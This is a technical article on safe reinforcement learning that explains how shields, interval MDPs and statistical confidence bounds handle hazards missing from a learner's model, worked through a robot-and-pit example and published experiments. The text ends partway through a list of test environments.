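# Discovering unknown hazards in safe reinforcement learning

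## What makes a hazard unknown to a safe learner?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Learning this way is a problem where errors do real damage, so researchers have developed a family of techniques called safe reinforcement learning. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort these techniques by where they intervene: in the reward, in a separate cost that the agent must keep low, or at run time, where a component called a shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent carries them out.

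Shields offer the strongest guarantees, and they depend on a list of unsafe states and a list of the states each action can lead to. A hazard is unknown to the learner when it is missing from either list.

### States, supports and shields

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions and, for every state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The states with non-zero probability are the successors of s under a, and they form the support. The support contains the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Keeping only the supports reduces an MDP to a graph with an arrow for each possible transition.

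Safety is defined by a subset U of the states, called the unsafe set. *SafeAdapt* (2026) describes this division of the state space as common in the field and uses the ice holes of Frozen Lake, a small grid-world benchmark, as its unsafe states. A safety label indicates whether a given state belongs to U. Designers can express rules about sequences of events, such as "a valve that opens must stay open for three seconds", in the same form by adding a memory of recent events to the state and labeling the combinations that break the rule as unsafe.

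A shield needs a danger rating for every state. Let r_h(s) be the smallest probability of entering U within h steps from s, assuming that the agent acts as safely as it can from there on. The rating is 1 for every state in U. For the other states it is 0 when h = 0, and for longer horizons it follows from the ratings one step shorter:

r_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r_{h−1}(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′. The risk of an action a is the same sum without the minimum, and the shield allows the action if that risk is at most a threshold ε. This is essentially the probabilistic shield that Koenighofer and colleagues define.

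### A pit that 300 trials missed

Suppose a robot takes the action "forward" from one tile 300 times. It moves ahead 240 times, stays put 60 times and never falls into a pit. Dividing these counts by 300 gives an empirical model with probabilities of 80% for moving ahead, 20% for staying put and zero for falling into the pit, although the true chance of a fall is 0.5%.

At that rate, a robot would fall 1.5 times on average in 300 trials, so the clean record involves some luck, but not much. A robot gets through one trial without falling with probability 0.995, and through all 300 with probability 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, in which case it has no evidence of the pit.

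A 0.5% risk of a fall at each step adds up over a route. Suppose the robot's route has 20 such steps and the robot cannot turn back once it has started. The probability of at least one fall is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, but the empirical model estimates it at zero. A shield with a 5% threshold would keep the robot off the route if it had the true probabilities, but with the estimated ones it lets the robot through. A stricter threshold would not help, because an estimated risk of zero is below any positive threshold.

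In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built a test environment where risk accumulates over many steps. The agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state at each step. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the higher-reward road, and 40.1% of episodes under its final policy were unsafe. Shields with horizons of up to 75 steps did not change that rate, but a horizon of 100 steps reduced it to zero.

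It matters that the robot cannot turn back. If it could stop safely on any tile, even a shield with the true probabilities would calculate a risk of only 0.5% at each step and would allow all 20 steps. Koenighofer and colleagues accept this as a known downside of judging each action separately. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids it by adding to each state the amount of risk that the agent may still take. However, tracking risk in this way only helps with hazards that the model includes, and the robot's model does not include the pit.

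### Three ways for a hazard to go missing

The risk of an action is the sum, over its successor states, of each state's probability multiplied by its danger rating. A hazard such as a pit adds nothing to this sum if its probability in the model is zero, its danger rating is zero, or the model has no state for it.

The hazard missed in the 300 trials is an unseen transition. The robot's map shows the pit and labels it "unsafe", and lacks only the arrow from the tile to the pit. This is the easiest case to handle, because a single recorded fall adds the arrow. The ordinary calculation then works, since the pit has rating 1, "forward" gets a positive risk, and the shield can take that risk into account. Finding out which successors an action can have, from data or other evidence, is called support discovery. It need not involve a fall, because statistical tests can check for outcomes that a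 sample has missed, and evidence can come from sources other than the robot's own trials.

Now suppose the label is missing instead. The map shows the pit as an ordinary low-lying tile, and the robot has fallen in often enough to correctly estimate the chance of falling at 0.5%. The support is complete and the probabilities are right, but the shield still computes a risk of zero because the pit is not in U. Koenighofer and colleagues note that if the model wrongly treats a state as unproblematic, the shield will not protect against reaching it.

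More trials cannot show a learner that a state is hazardous if it records only transitions, which are triples of state, action and next state. Two worlds can have identical transition probabilities even if the low tile wrecks the owner's equipment in one and is harmless in the other. The same policy produces the same distribution of records in both, so no method that uses only the records can tell them apart. Transition data can, however, help extend an existing set of unsafe states. Koenighofer and colleagues find the dangerous states of a drone's flight map by working backwards from the cells where it would hit a building. Each round adds the cells from which the wind could force the drone into a cell already on the list. But someone has to supply the initial unsafe states, and the procedure returns an empty set if there are none. The missing information has to come from another kind of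 signal, such as damage, a sensor reading or a person's judgement.

In the remaining case the model has no pit at all, labelled or otherwise. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study decision makers who start with an incomplete set of states and actions. They do not regard missing states as a major problem, since an agent that tries its known actions will run into new states and can then plan with them. Standard learning algorithms already work in this way. For an agent that only wants reward this is reasonable. A safe learner is worse off on two counts: it finds the new state by entering it, which with a pit is the accident itself, and the new state arrives without a label. Transition discovery thus supplies the state and the arrow leading to it, and leaves the learner with the missing-label problem. (Halpern and colleagues worry more about missing actions. An action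 that the robot never takes cannot hurt it, though the action it lacks may be the safe detour.)

Even an accident may add no new state to the learner's map if its state description lacks the relevant variable. Suppose the floor is wet on one pass in ten, and the robot falls on 5% of wet passes but never on dry ones. It then falls on 0.5% of all passes. If its state description leaves out moisture, the robot will record occasional falls from the same tile, and no single record will show that a variable is missing. If the description included moisture, the shield could block "forward" on wet floors and allow it on dry ones. *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) deals with such unforeseen variables and relies on expert advice to reveal them, whereas earlier work relied on the agent's own exploration.

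### Chance and ignorance

"The robot may fall" expresses two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that remains however much data one collects. Even if we knew that the chance of falling into the pit at the next step was exactly 0.5%, we could not predict whether the robot would fall. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with data, as when we don't know whether that chance is 0.5%, 1% or zero. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, illustrate both with a car. Accelerating it with the same force gives a slightly different speed each time, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Its mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, which is epistemic uncertainty that better measurement can reduce. An MDP with imperfectly known probabilities combines the two, which they call "epistemic uncertainty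 (...) about the aleatoric uncertainty".

After 300 trials, the robot's estimate that "forward" leaves it in place 20% of the time has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. After 30,000 trials with the same proportions, the error would be about 0.23 points. The extra trials would reduce the epistemic uncertainty about the rate by a factor of ten, but the outcome of the next step would be just as unpredictable.

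The same arithmetic fails for the pit. The textbook standard error of a proportion p̂ estimated from n trials is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is zero when p̂ = 0. Applied mechanically, the formula therefore attaches no uncertainty to the estimate that the unseen fall has zero probability, even though the data leave open whether the fall is possible. Uncertainty about the support, the set of possible outcomes, is also epistemic, but a model that lists only "ahead" and "stay put" cannot represent it.

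Epistemic uncertainty therefore shrinks with data only when the data bear on the question. Thirty thousand more transitions will not reduce the uncertainty about a missing label. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can also shift. To a robot without a moisture reading, the 0.5% looks like pure chance, but with the reading, part of it turns out to have been due to missing information. Badings and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible only in the sense that gathering the missing knowledge is not realistically possible, and they grant that what counts as realistic may be a philosophical question.

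### What the designers of early shields had to supply

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning. Before training, the designer supplies a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model that must allow everything the real environment can do. An algorithm then treats safety as a game, without probabilities, in which the environment picks the worst outcome the abstraction allows. The shield permits only actions after which the agent can still win, meaning that it can keep meeting the specification.

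Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The outflow is at most 1 litre per second, the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm uses these facts to derive a shield that blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could then make the tank overflow. The shield depends on the inflow bound being correct, and if the pipe could deliver 4 litres per second, the real tank could overflow despite the shield.

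If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, from which the shield's side always wins. This is sound for their purpose, because they promise safety only in environments that conform to the abstraction. Oddly, though, if "forward" in the abstraction either moves the robot ahead or leaves it in place, a fall into the pit counts as a win. A designer who makes the opposite mistake, listing the pit as a possible outcome when it is not one, keeps the guarantee. The robot only loses some freedom of movement, though in this all-or-nothing setting the shield would ban "forward" outright.

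*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) added probabilities so that an agent could accept small risks. It tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse with service robots. The designer still supplies the map and the unsafe set, but the method estimates the behaviour of the other moving agents from observation. For each situation, it counts how often an opponent took each route and divides by the total, the same calculation that gave the robot 80%, 20% and zero. A move the opponent never made in the sample therefore receives probability zero. The paper mentions a softmax, a formula that gives every listed option some positive weight, as an alternative to plain division, but a route missing from the map would have no weight under either.

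Under the shield's blocking rule, the difference between zero and almost zero risk is unusually important. The shield blocks an action if δ times its risk exceeds the risk of the safest available action, where δ is a parameter between 0 and 1. If the robot has a detour with no risk, the shield would block "forward" for every δ above zero if it used the true risk of 0.5%, but it allows "forward" for every δ because it uses the estimated risk of zero.

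Designers still supply much of this by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a workflow that generates the complete model from a simulator and computes the shield once, before training, using a state label named "AgentLava". The method of Brorholt and colleagues needs less prior information. It learns the transition probabilities while the agent trains, but it must be given the states, the safe set and the graph of possible transitions. They argue, correctly, that assuming a known graph is much more realistic than assuming exact probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) also run experiments without a known graph, but they must then assume a minimum transition probability (a lower bound on every non-zero probability), and their states still come with labels. Both groups replace single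 probability estimates with ranges. Brorholt and colleagues do this with an interval MDP, which specifies only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability.

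## What does an interval MDP assume about hazards?

An interval MDP represents every MDP whose transition probabilities lie within its lower and upper bounds. If the real environment is one of these MDPs, any safety level that holds in the worst of them also holds in the environment.

A robust shield uses the worst MDP in the set as its model, and an optimistic shield uses the best. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30%, where the acceptable risk is 20%. The robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

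### The adversary's move

To find the worst case, imagine an adversary who waits for the agent to choose an action and then chooses the probabilities. The danger rating of a state becomes

R_h(s) = min over a of max over μ of Σ μ(s′) · R_{h−1}(s′)

where μ runs over all distributions that the bounds allow for s and a. Value iteration repeats this step for longer and longer horizons.

The maximum is easy to compute. The adversary first gives every successor its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the most dangerous successor, filling each one to its upper bound before moving to the next.

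The robot's action "forward" has bounds of 75.0% to 84.4% for moving ahead, 15.6% to 25.0% for staying put and 0 to 1.2% for falling into the pit. This example assumes danger ratings of 3% for the tile ahead, 8% for the present tile and 100% for the pit. The lower bounds add up to 90.6%, which leaves 9.4 percentage points for the adversary to assign. It puts 1.2 points on the pit and the other 8.2 on staying put, which rises to 23.8%, and leaves moving ahead at 75.0%. The worst-case risk is then 1.2% + 0.08 × 23.8% + 0.03 × 75.0%, or about 5.4%. The observed frequencies of 80%, 20% and zero would give 4.0%, and the best case is 3.8%. With a limit of 5%, only the robust shield blocks the action.

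The adversary chooses transition probabilities separately for each state and action. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) points out that this ignores dependencies, such as a common failure rate that affects many transitions. The family of MDPs then includes combinations of probabilities that could never occur together, and the resulting shield is more cautious than the data require.

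### From counts to bounds

The bounds usually come from counts. One standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. After n independent trials, the frequency exceeds the true probability by c or more with probability at most e^(−2c²n). Allowing for errors in both directions, setting the total equal to an error probability δ and solving for c gives the half-width of the interval:

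c = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 300 trials and δ = 5%, c is 7.8 percentage points, so a robot that has never fallen in those trials would have to allow for a fall rate of up to 7.8% per step.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper bound is the largest event probability at which a count as low as the observed one still has at least a δ/2 chance of occurring. For zero falls in 300 trials, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 1.22%. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared several such methods and found Clopper–Pearson intervals particularly narrow for frequencies near 0 or 1, and rare hazards have frequencies near 0. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses these intervals in all its experiments because they are typically tighter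 than Hoeffding's.

On the 20-step route, moving ahead and staying put both leave the robot with one fewer step to go, so only the bound on falling affects the risk. The worst-case risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0122)²⁰, or about 22%. Certifying a limit of 5% per run requires a bound of 0.256% per step, which takes 1,439 trials without a fall. The true rate of 0.5% is above that bound, so the robot should not be certified, and it would have only a 0.07% chance of completing 1,439 trials without a fall.

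These figures use a single interval. A guarantee for the whole model needs every interval to be right, and the usual way to get it is the union bound, under which the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities. A designer who wants 95% confidence overall therefore divides the allowed 5% error among the transitions. Transitions that are certain need no share, and Meggendorfer and colleagues note that an action with two successors needs only one interval, since the two probabilities sum to 1.

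| Interval for the fall | Upper bound per step after 300 clean trials | Worst case over 20 steps | Clean trials needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, one interval | 1.22% | 22% | 1,439 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 5% divided over 3 transitions | 1.58% | 27% | 1,867 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 5% divided over 4,800 transitions | 3.97% | 56% | 4,744 |
| Hoeffding, one interval | 7.84% | 80% | about 281,000 |

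Dividing the confidence adds fairly few trials, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions. Hoeffding's inequality requires many trials for a rare event, because the half-width shrinks only with the square root of n. The calculation also assumes that the same trials count for all 20 steps. If the steps cross 20 different tiles, the robot may pool its data only if the designer knows that the tiles share one fall probability. Schnitzer and colleagues call this approach parameter tying. Without that knowledge, each tile needs its own 1,439 clean trials, or 28,780 in all.

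The square root in the half-width formula is missing from at least one text version of the paper by Brorholt and colleagues, which gives log(2/δ)/(2n). For 300 trials, that would make the half-width 0.61 percentage points, which is too narrow. If the true fall rate were just above 0.61%, the robot would still complete 300 trials without a fall about 16% of the time. The interval would miss the true rate in those cases, far more often than the promised 5%. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), from which Brorholt and colleagues take their estimators, includes the square root, as does the derivation in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019). The omission doesn't establish whether their code has the same error, but their default experiments use a different estimator.

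### Two conventions for a fall that nobody has seen

In the calculation above, the robot's model included the pit as a possible outcome with a count of zero. Whether a model includes an outcome that has not been observed depends on a convention about zeros.

Under the known-support assumption, the designer lists the successors of every action. Each listed transition gets a lower bound above zero, and every other transition has probability zero. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) call this requirement graph preservation, and their algorithm takes the support as an input. Brorholt and colleagues set the smallest permitted lower bound at 10⁻⁸, whereas *Strategy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes Under Limited Sampling Access* (2023) describes a version that uses the minimum transition probability.

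If the designer has listed the pit, its interval after 300 clean trials runs from 10⁻⁸ to 1.22%, and the robust shield works as described. The tiny lower bound makes no practical difference over 20 steps. If the designer has left the pit out, the adversary can only shift probability between moving ahead and staying put, so the worst-case risk is zero regardless of the number of trials. The 95% confidence does not help, because it covers only the probabilities of the listed transitions and assumes the list is complete. A recorded fall would contradict this model, and adjusting the intervals could not fix it.

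Schnitzer and colleagues allow lower bounds of zero, so every state on the map is a potential successor of every action. An interval such as 0 to 1.22% means that a fall may or may not be possible. If the robot has never tried an action, the interval for every state is 0 to 1, and the adversary can send the robot straight to the worst state on the map. This convention protects the robot from the pit even if nobody thought to list the transition into it.

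The main difficulty with allowing every possible transition is that the adversary can assign probability to many unseen ones at once. Suppose the map shows ten pits, each with an upper bound of 1.22%. The adversary can raise the probability of one pit after another until it has used the 9.4 percentage points that the lower bounds for the other outcomes leave free. Over 20 steps, the worst-case risk comes to about 86%. Most of this risk comes from bounding each pit separately, since the same 300 clean trials also limit the combined chance of falling into the ten pits to 1.22%. The larger number of intervals is a smaller problem. A grid world with 400 states and four actions has 640,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Dividing the 5% error probability among all of them raises the number of clean trials needed from 4,744, for a known graph with three successors per action, to 6,652.

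Known support remains popular partly because some questions have no useful answer without it. If a robot walks forever and its fall rate is known only to lie between zero and 1.22%, its total risk of falling could be zero, if falls are impossible, or 100%, if they are merely rare. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) explains that with neither a known support nor a minimum transition probability, no finite sample can rule out an unseen transition, so PAC guarantees for reaching a state over an unlimited horizon are impossible in general. The problem does not arise for a fixed number of steps. Schnitzer and colleagues also solve their reachability problems with zero lower bounds, and recommend a small positive bound only for more general specifications, where a change in the graph complicates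 the computation.

Neither convention adds missing safety labels or new states. If the low tile is not in the unsafe set U, its danger rating stays at zero, and even an interval from 0 to 1 contributes no risk. "Every state on the map" is still a fixed list, so an unmapped pit has no interval.

### Learning the shield during training

Brorholt and colleagues rebuild their shield every 1,000 episodes while the agent is still learning. The program counts the agent's transitions, an estimator turns the counts into a new model, and the model checker PRISM computes a new shield from that model. The shield allows an action if the agent can still keep its risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

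They compared three estimators, and the running example shows how differently these treat a listed but unseen fall:

- MAP (maximum a posteriori) produces single probabilities. It adds a fixed number of imaginary observations to each listed successor, nine in these experiments, so the fall gets 9/327, or 2.8%.
- PAC puts Hoeffding intervals around the MAP estimate. Strictly speaking, Hoeffding's inequality covers intervals around the observed frequency, which equals the MAP estimate only when there are no imaginary observations.
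- LUI (linearly updating intervals) starts with a wide interval and averages each bound with the data. It converges to the true probabilities but comes without a PAC guarantee.

LUI is the default. If its initial interval runs almost from 0 to 1 and counts as ten observations, 300 trials without a fall lower the upper bound on the probability of a fall to 10/310, or 3.2%. The interval for moving ahead becomes 77.4% to 80.6%, a third as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval. LUI's intervals are therefore rather conservative for outcomes that have never been recorded and too narrow for frequent ones.

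The experiments cover 21 configurations, each repeated 100 times, in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. One is the choice between the safe and the risky road. In the others, an aircraft must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random, an ant must walk around a predator and may slip towards it, an agent must avoid sinkholes on the way to several goals, and another must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Brorholt and colleagues compare the adaptive shield with an agent that has penalties for unsafe behaviour but no shield, and with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities.

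In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle did. The trade-off between safety and reward is clearest in the gravity environment. Without a shield, 99.2% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe, compared with 4.5% with the oracle and 3.9% with the adaptive shield. But the average reward fell from 30.35 without a shield to 19.86 with the oracle and 8.27 with the adaptive shield.

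The aircraft result is less reassuring, because 8.3% of episodes were unsafe under the default settings even though the shield's threshold was 5%. The other plane's random movements take many observations to learn, and in most cases the shield found no action that met the threshold and used its fallback rule. The threshold therefore applies only to individual actions, and only when some action can meet it, so it does not limit the risk of an episode.

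The effect of the lookahead horizon also depended on the environment. In the gravity environment, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 47.1% with a horizon of 6 steps to 13.2% with 50 and 1.5% with 200, while the reward dropped from 24.61 to 1.24. Near the predator and the sinkholes, the horizon made little difference to safety. Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, so looking further ahead than that changed nothing.

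Looking further ahead lets a shield account for danger that builds up over many steps, but it also compounds any overestimate of the risk per step. With the bound of 1.22% per step, a robust shield with a 5% limit allows the robot onto the route when the shield looks four steps ahead and blocks it at five. With the true probability of 0.5%, the shield would start blocking at 11 steps. Imprecise estimates may therefore explain part of the reward that the gravity agent lost at long horizons, though the gravity well is itself dangerous.

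### A shield that blocks its own data

Suppose the pit does not exist. After 300 clean trials, the robust shield still calculates a risk of 22% and closes the route. Another 1,139 clean trials would open it, but the robot cannot collect them while the route is closed. Brorholt and colleagues observed this kind of failure in practice. A robust shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data, so it may permanently keep the agent away from safe areas.

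Caution can even make the final policy less safe. In the aircraft environment, the agent found an imperfect route early on. Repeated use narrowed the intervals along that route, which made it look safer than unexplored alternatives, so later versions of the shield kept the agent on it. Optimistic shields let the agent try more alternatives and led to safer policies in this environment. But optimism offers no protection against an unseen hazard. The optimistic shield uses the lower bound on the probability of a fall, which is practically zero, so it sends the robot down the route just as the plain frequencies would.

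The frequency of updates may matter for the same reason. Near the predator, 4.5% of episodes were unsafe when the shield was updated every 1,000 episodes, compared with 9.7% when it was updated every 250. An early shield based on little data may have steered the agent onto a poor route. The pattern did not hold in the gravity environment, where the most frequent updates produced no unsafe episodes but a negative average reward.

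Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent explore outside the shield. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of taking a random action, chosen from all available actions, including those the shield would block. When they restricted random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. This kept the agent from finding better routes near the predator and the gravity well, but hardly affected the reward in some other environments.

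With random exploration, the shield no longer controls every step. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance of at least one random choice is 99.4%. If the robot at the start of its route chooses between "forward" and a detour, a 5% exploration rate sends it down the closed route on one arrival in 40. The missing 1,139 steps amount to 57 complete runs, which would take about 2,280 arrivals. If the pit does exist, those steps would cause 5.7 falls on average, so the robot would almost certainly discover the hazard by falling in. Brorholt and colleagues suggest steering exploration towards actions with little data, which would save time but would not make individual trials safer.

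Adaptive updates also weaken the statistical guarantee. An interval's 90% confidence holds for a sample size fixed in advance. Kueffner and colleagues show that a program that keeps recalculating such intervals, using the full error allowance each time, can have a much higher overall error rate, and they find this mistake in several earlier methods for verifying MDPs. Their argument also applies to shields. In a run of 10,000 episodes with an update every 1,000, nine shields are computed from data. If each uses an error allowance of 10%, the union bound guarantees only a 10% chance that all nine models contain the true probabilities. The shield adds to the problem because it affects which data are collected next. An action that looks bad after a few unlucky outcomes is rarely tried again, so there are few new data to correct the estimate.

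One solution is to divide the error allowance over time as well as over transitions. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. In their tests of MDP verification, an implementation using them needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. Confidence sequences would repair the guarantee of an adaptive PAC shield, provided the support is known.

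### Shielding from a fixed dataset

If experiments are too dangerous, the learner may have to rely on a dataset that someone else has collected. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such a dataset. They assume that the transition graph, the unsafe states and a set of target states are known. They build Hoeffding intervals from the counts in the dataset, and the shield allows an action if, even in the worst case, the agent has a sufficient probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state.

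The requirement to reach a target makes up for some missing labels. If the robot falls into an unlabelled pit and cannot get out, it never reaches the target, and the run counts as a failure. An unlabelled low tile that damages the robot but lets it continue would still count as safe.

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with a method that improves on the baseline policy, which is the policy that generated the data. Where a state-action pair is too rare in the dataset, the method keeps the baseline's behaviour, so it is only as safe there as the baseline. They therefore shield the baseline first, by removing the actions that the shield blocks and spreading their probability equally over the allowed ones.

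They tested this on four benchmarks, from a river with 26 states to a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000, and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded methods did better than the unshielded ones with little data, and the two generally converged with plenty of data. The difference was greatest in the worst cases. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better on average than all unshielded runs did on average, for every size of dataset. On Frozen Lake, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

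Galesloot and colleagues infer safety from the reward, so their evidence on it is indirect. Unsafe states carry a negative reward, so a policy with a negative total must sometimes enter them. A policy with a positive total may still enter them, since rewards from successful runs can outweigh occasional accidents. More data narrowed the intervals, which let more actions meet the shielded baseline's fixed threshold, and in some benchmarks the baseline performed worse with these extra actions available.

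When the dataset has no observations of an action, the shield's decision depends on which successors the graph lists. Hoeffding's inequality then imposes no limit, and the adversary can send almost all the probability to the worst listed successor. If that successor is the pit, the shield blocks "forward". If the designer forgot to list the pit and the remaining successors are safe, the shield can approve "forward" without any data on it.

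States that never occur in the dataset are even harder to handle. In the experiments, the baseline policy is estimated from the same data and is assumed to choose uniformly at random in unvisited states. If the intervals there are so wide that no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the action with the best worst case and any others close to it, and the agent picks among them at random. The formal guarantee, which holds with 90% confidence in these experiments, assumes that every state has at least one sufficiently safe action, so it does not apply when the shield uses this fallback.

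## How does a learner find outcomes it has never observed?

An interval MDP can bound the probabilities of only the outcomes on its list. When nobody can supply that list, the learner has to build it from data. It must observe a fall if falls are possible, and decide when it has looked long enough. The second task is harder, because data without a fall does not by itself show that falls are impossible.

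### No finite sample proves absence

The robot's 300 trials without a fall are consistent with "forward" never leading to the pit. They are also consistent with a fall rate of 0.1%, which would produce such a record 74% of the time, or 0.01%, which would do so 97% of the time. More trials only lower the fall rate that could go undetected. A fall rate of one in a hundred million would still produce a million trials without a fall 99% of the time.

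Suppose a learner declares falls impossible after n trials without one. If each trial actually has a probability p > 0 of a fall, the learner makes this false declaration with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For any fixed n, that probability approaches 100% as p approaches zero, so no number of trials keeps the chance of error below 5% for every possible p. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the same limit for Clopper–Pearson intervals, whose upper bound on the probability of an unseen successor state shrinks with more data but never reaches zero.

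For some purposes, the learner doesn't need to prove that an outcome is impossible. For example, 1,439 clean trials would certify the 20-step route, but they would not prove that reaching the pit has zero probability. The learner does need that proof to delete the arrow to the pit from its model or to bound the risk over an unlimited number of steps.

### What a minimum probability adds

A minimum transition probability, p_min, rules out arbitrarily rare outcomes by assumption. A fall is then either impossible or happens at a rate of at least p_min, and in the second case n trials miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Setting this equal to an error probability δ gives the number of trials:

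n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

With p_min = 1% and δ = 5%, the answer is 299.

This figure covers one successor that the designer has named, such as the pit. Finding every successor of an action that has a probability of at least 1% takes more trials. There can be at most 100 such successors, since the probabilities sum to 1. By the union bound, the chance of missing at least one after n trials is at most 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 757 trials. In a grid world with 400 states and four actions, reaching 95% confidence for all 1,600 state-action pairs together takes 1,491 trials of each, or about 2.4 million in total.

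The learner needs fewer trials if the designer can say beforehand which outcomes to expect. Suppose she names "ahead" and "stay put" before the trials begin. All other outcomes then count as a single event, a surprise, which has a probability of at least p_min if any of them is possible. So 299 trials without a surprise are enough, however many states the map has, and they also cover states that are not on the map. The designer has to name the outcomes before looking at the data, because a list drawn up afterwards would leave out the outcomes that the sample happened to miss.

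All of this depends on p_min being right, and in the running example the robot assumes 1% when the true fall rate is 0.5%. It would delete the arrow to the pit after 300 clean trials and claim 95% confidence, yet about 22% of robots on this tile would complete 300 trials without falling. With p_min = 0.5%, the robot would need 598 trials, and the chance of missing the fall in all of them would be the intended 5%. The calculation takes p_min as given, so the stated confidence doesn't account for the possibility that p_min is too high.

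### Why one rule needs 25,000 trials

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead compute a separate interval for each successor and add up the lower bounds for the observed successors. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another successor, so the learner can treat its list of successors as complete at the chosen confidence level.

After 300 trials, the lower bounds for moving ahead and staying put add up to 90.6%, well short of the required 99%. If the pit does not exist and the frequencies stay at 80% and 20%, a normal approximation puts each lower bound 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n) below its frequency, where n is the number of trials. The two gaps must add up to less than 1 percentage point, which takes about 24,600 trials. The exact intervals are slightly wider, so they require about 24,800.

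That is over 80 times as many as the 299 trials above, because the rule requires more information than the learner needs. To bring the sum of the lower bounds close to 100%, the learner must know quite precisely how often the robot moves ahead and how often it stays put, although the split between them doesn't affect whether it can fall. The rule also adds two errors that cannot occur together. If the sample contains too many moves ahead, it contains too few stays, so the two frequencies cannot both be too high when nothing else has happened. Treating "ahead or stay put" as one event avoids both problems. That event occurred in every trial, and its Clopper–Pearson lower bound passes 99% after 368 trials. This is still more than 299 because half of the interval's error allowance goes to the upper bound.

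| What the learner wants to establish with 95% confidence | Trials, p_min = 1% | Trials, p_min = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| One named successor is impossible | 299 | 598 |
| Nothing can happen except two outcomes named beforehand | 299 | 598 |
| The sample contains every successor of one action | 757 | 1,655 |
| The same for all 1,600 state-action pairs, trials per pair | 1,491 | 3,127 |
| Sum of separate lower bounds, one action | about 24,800 | about 98,700 |
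| Sum of separate lower bounds, error divided over 640,000 transitions | about 185,000 | about 739,000 |

Halving p_min roughly doubles the requirement in the first four rows and quadruples it in the last two, where the intervals must be half as wide.

The stricter rule requires no extra computation, because the learner already needs the intervals for its shield, and nobody has to name the expected outcomes. Because the rule requires so much data, it also gives some protection against a wrong p_min. A robot with a true fall rate of 0.5% would fall about 124 times in 24,800 trials, so it would discover the pit long before it had enough data to delete the arrow.

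### Tests with known and unknown support

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and one used plain observed frequencies. The other two used intervals, in one case with a known transition graph and in the other with only p_min. They ran all four on two versions each of three environments:

- In media streaming, the agent refills a data buffer at a slow or fast rate. The first version limits how often it may choose "fast". The second has a danger level that rises and falls at random.
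- In a 15 × 15 grid world, the agent must avoid bombs, and each move goes wrong with probability 10%. The second version tolerates a bomb if the agent reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for one more.
- In Pac-Man, the agent collects coins while a partly random ghost chases it. In the slippery version, 10% of its own moves go wrong as well.

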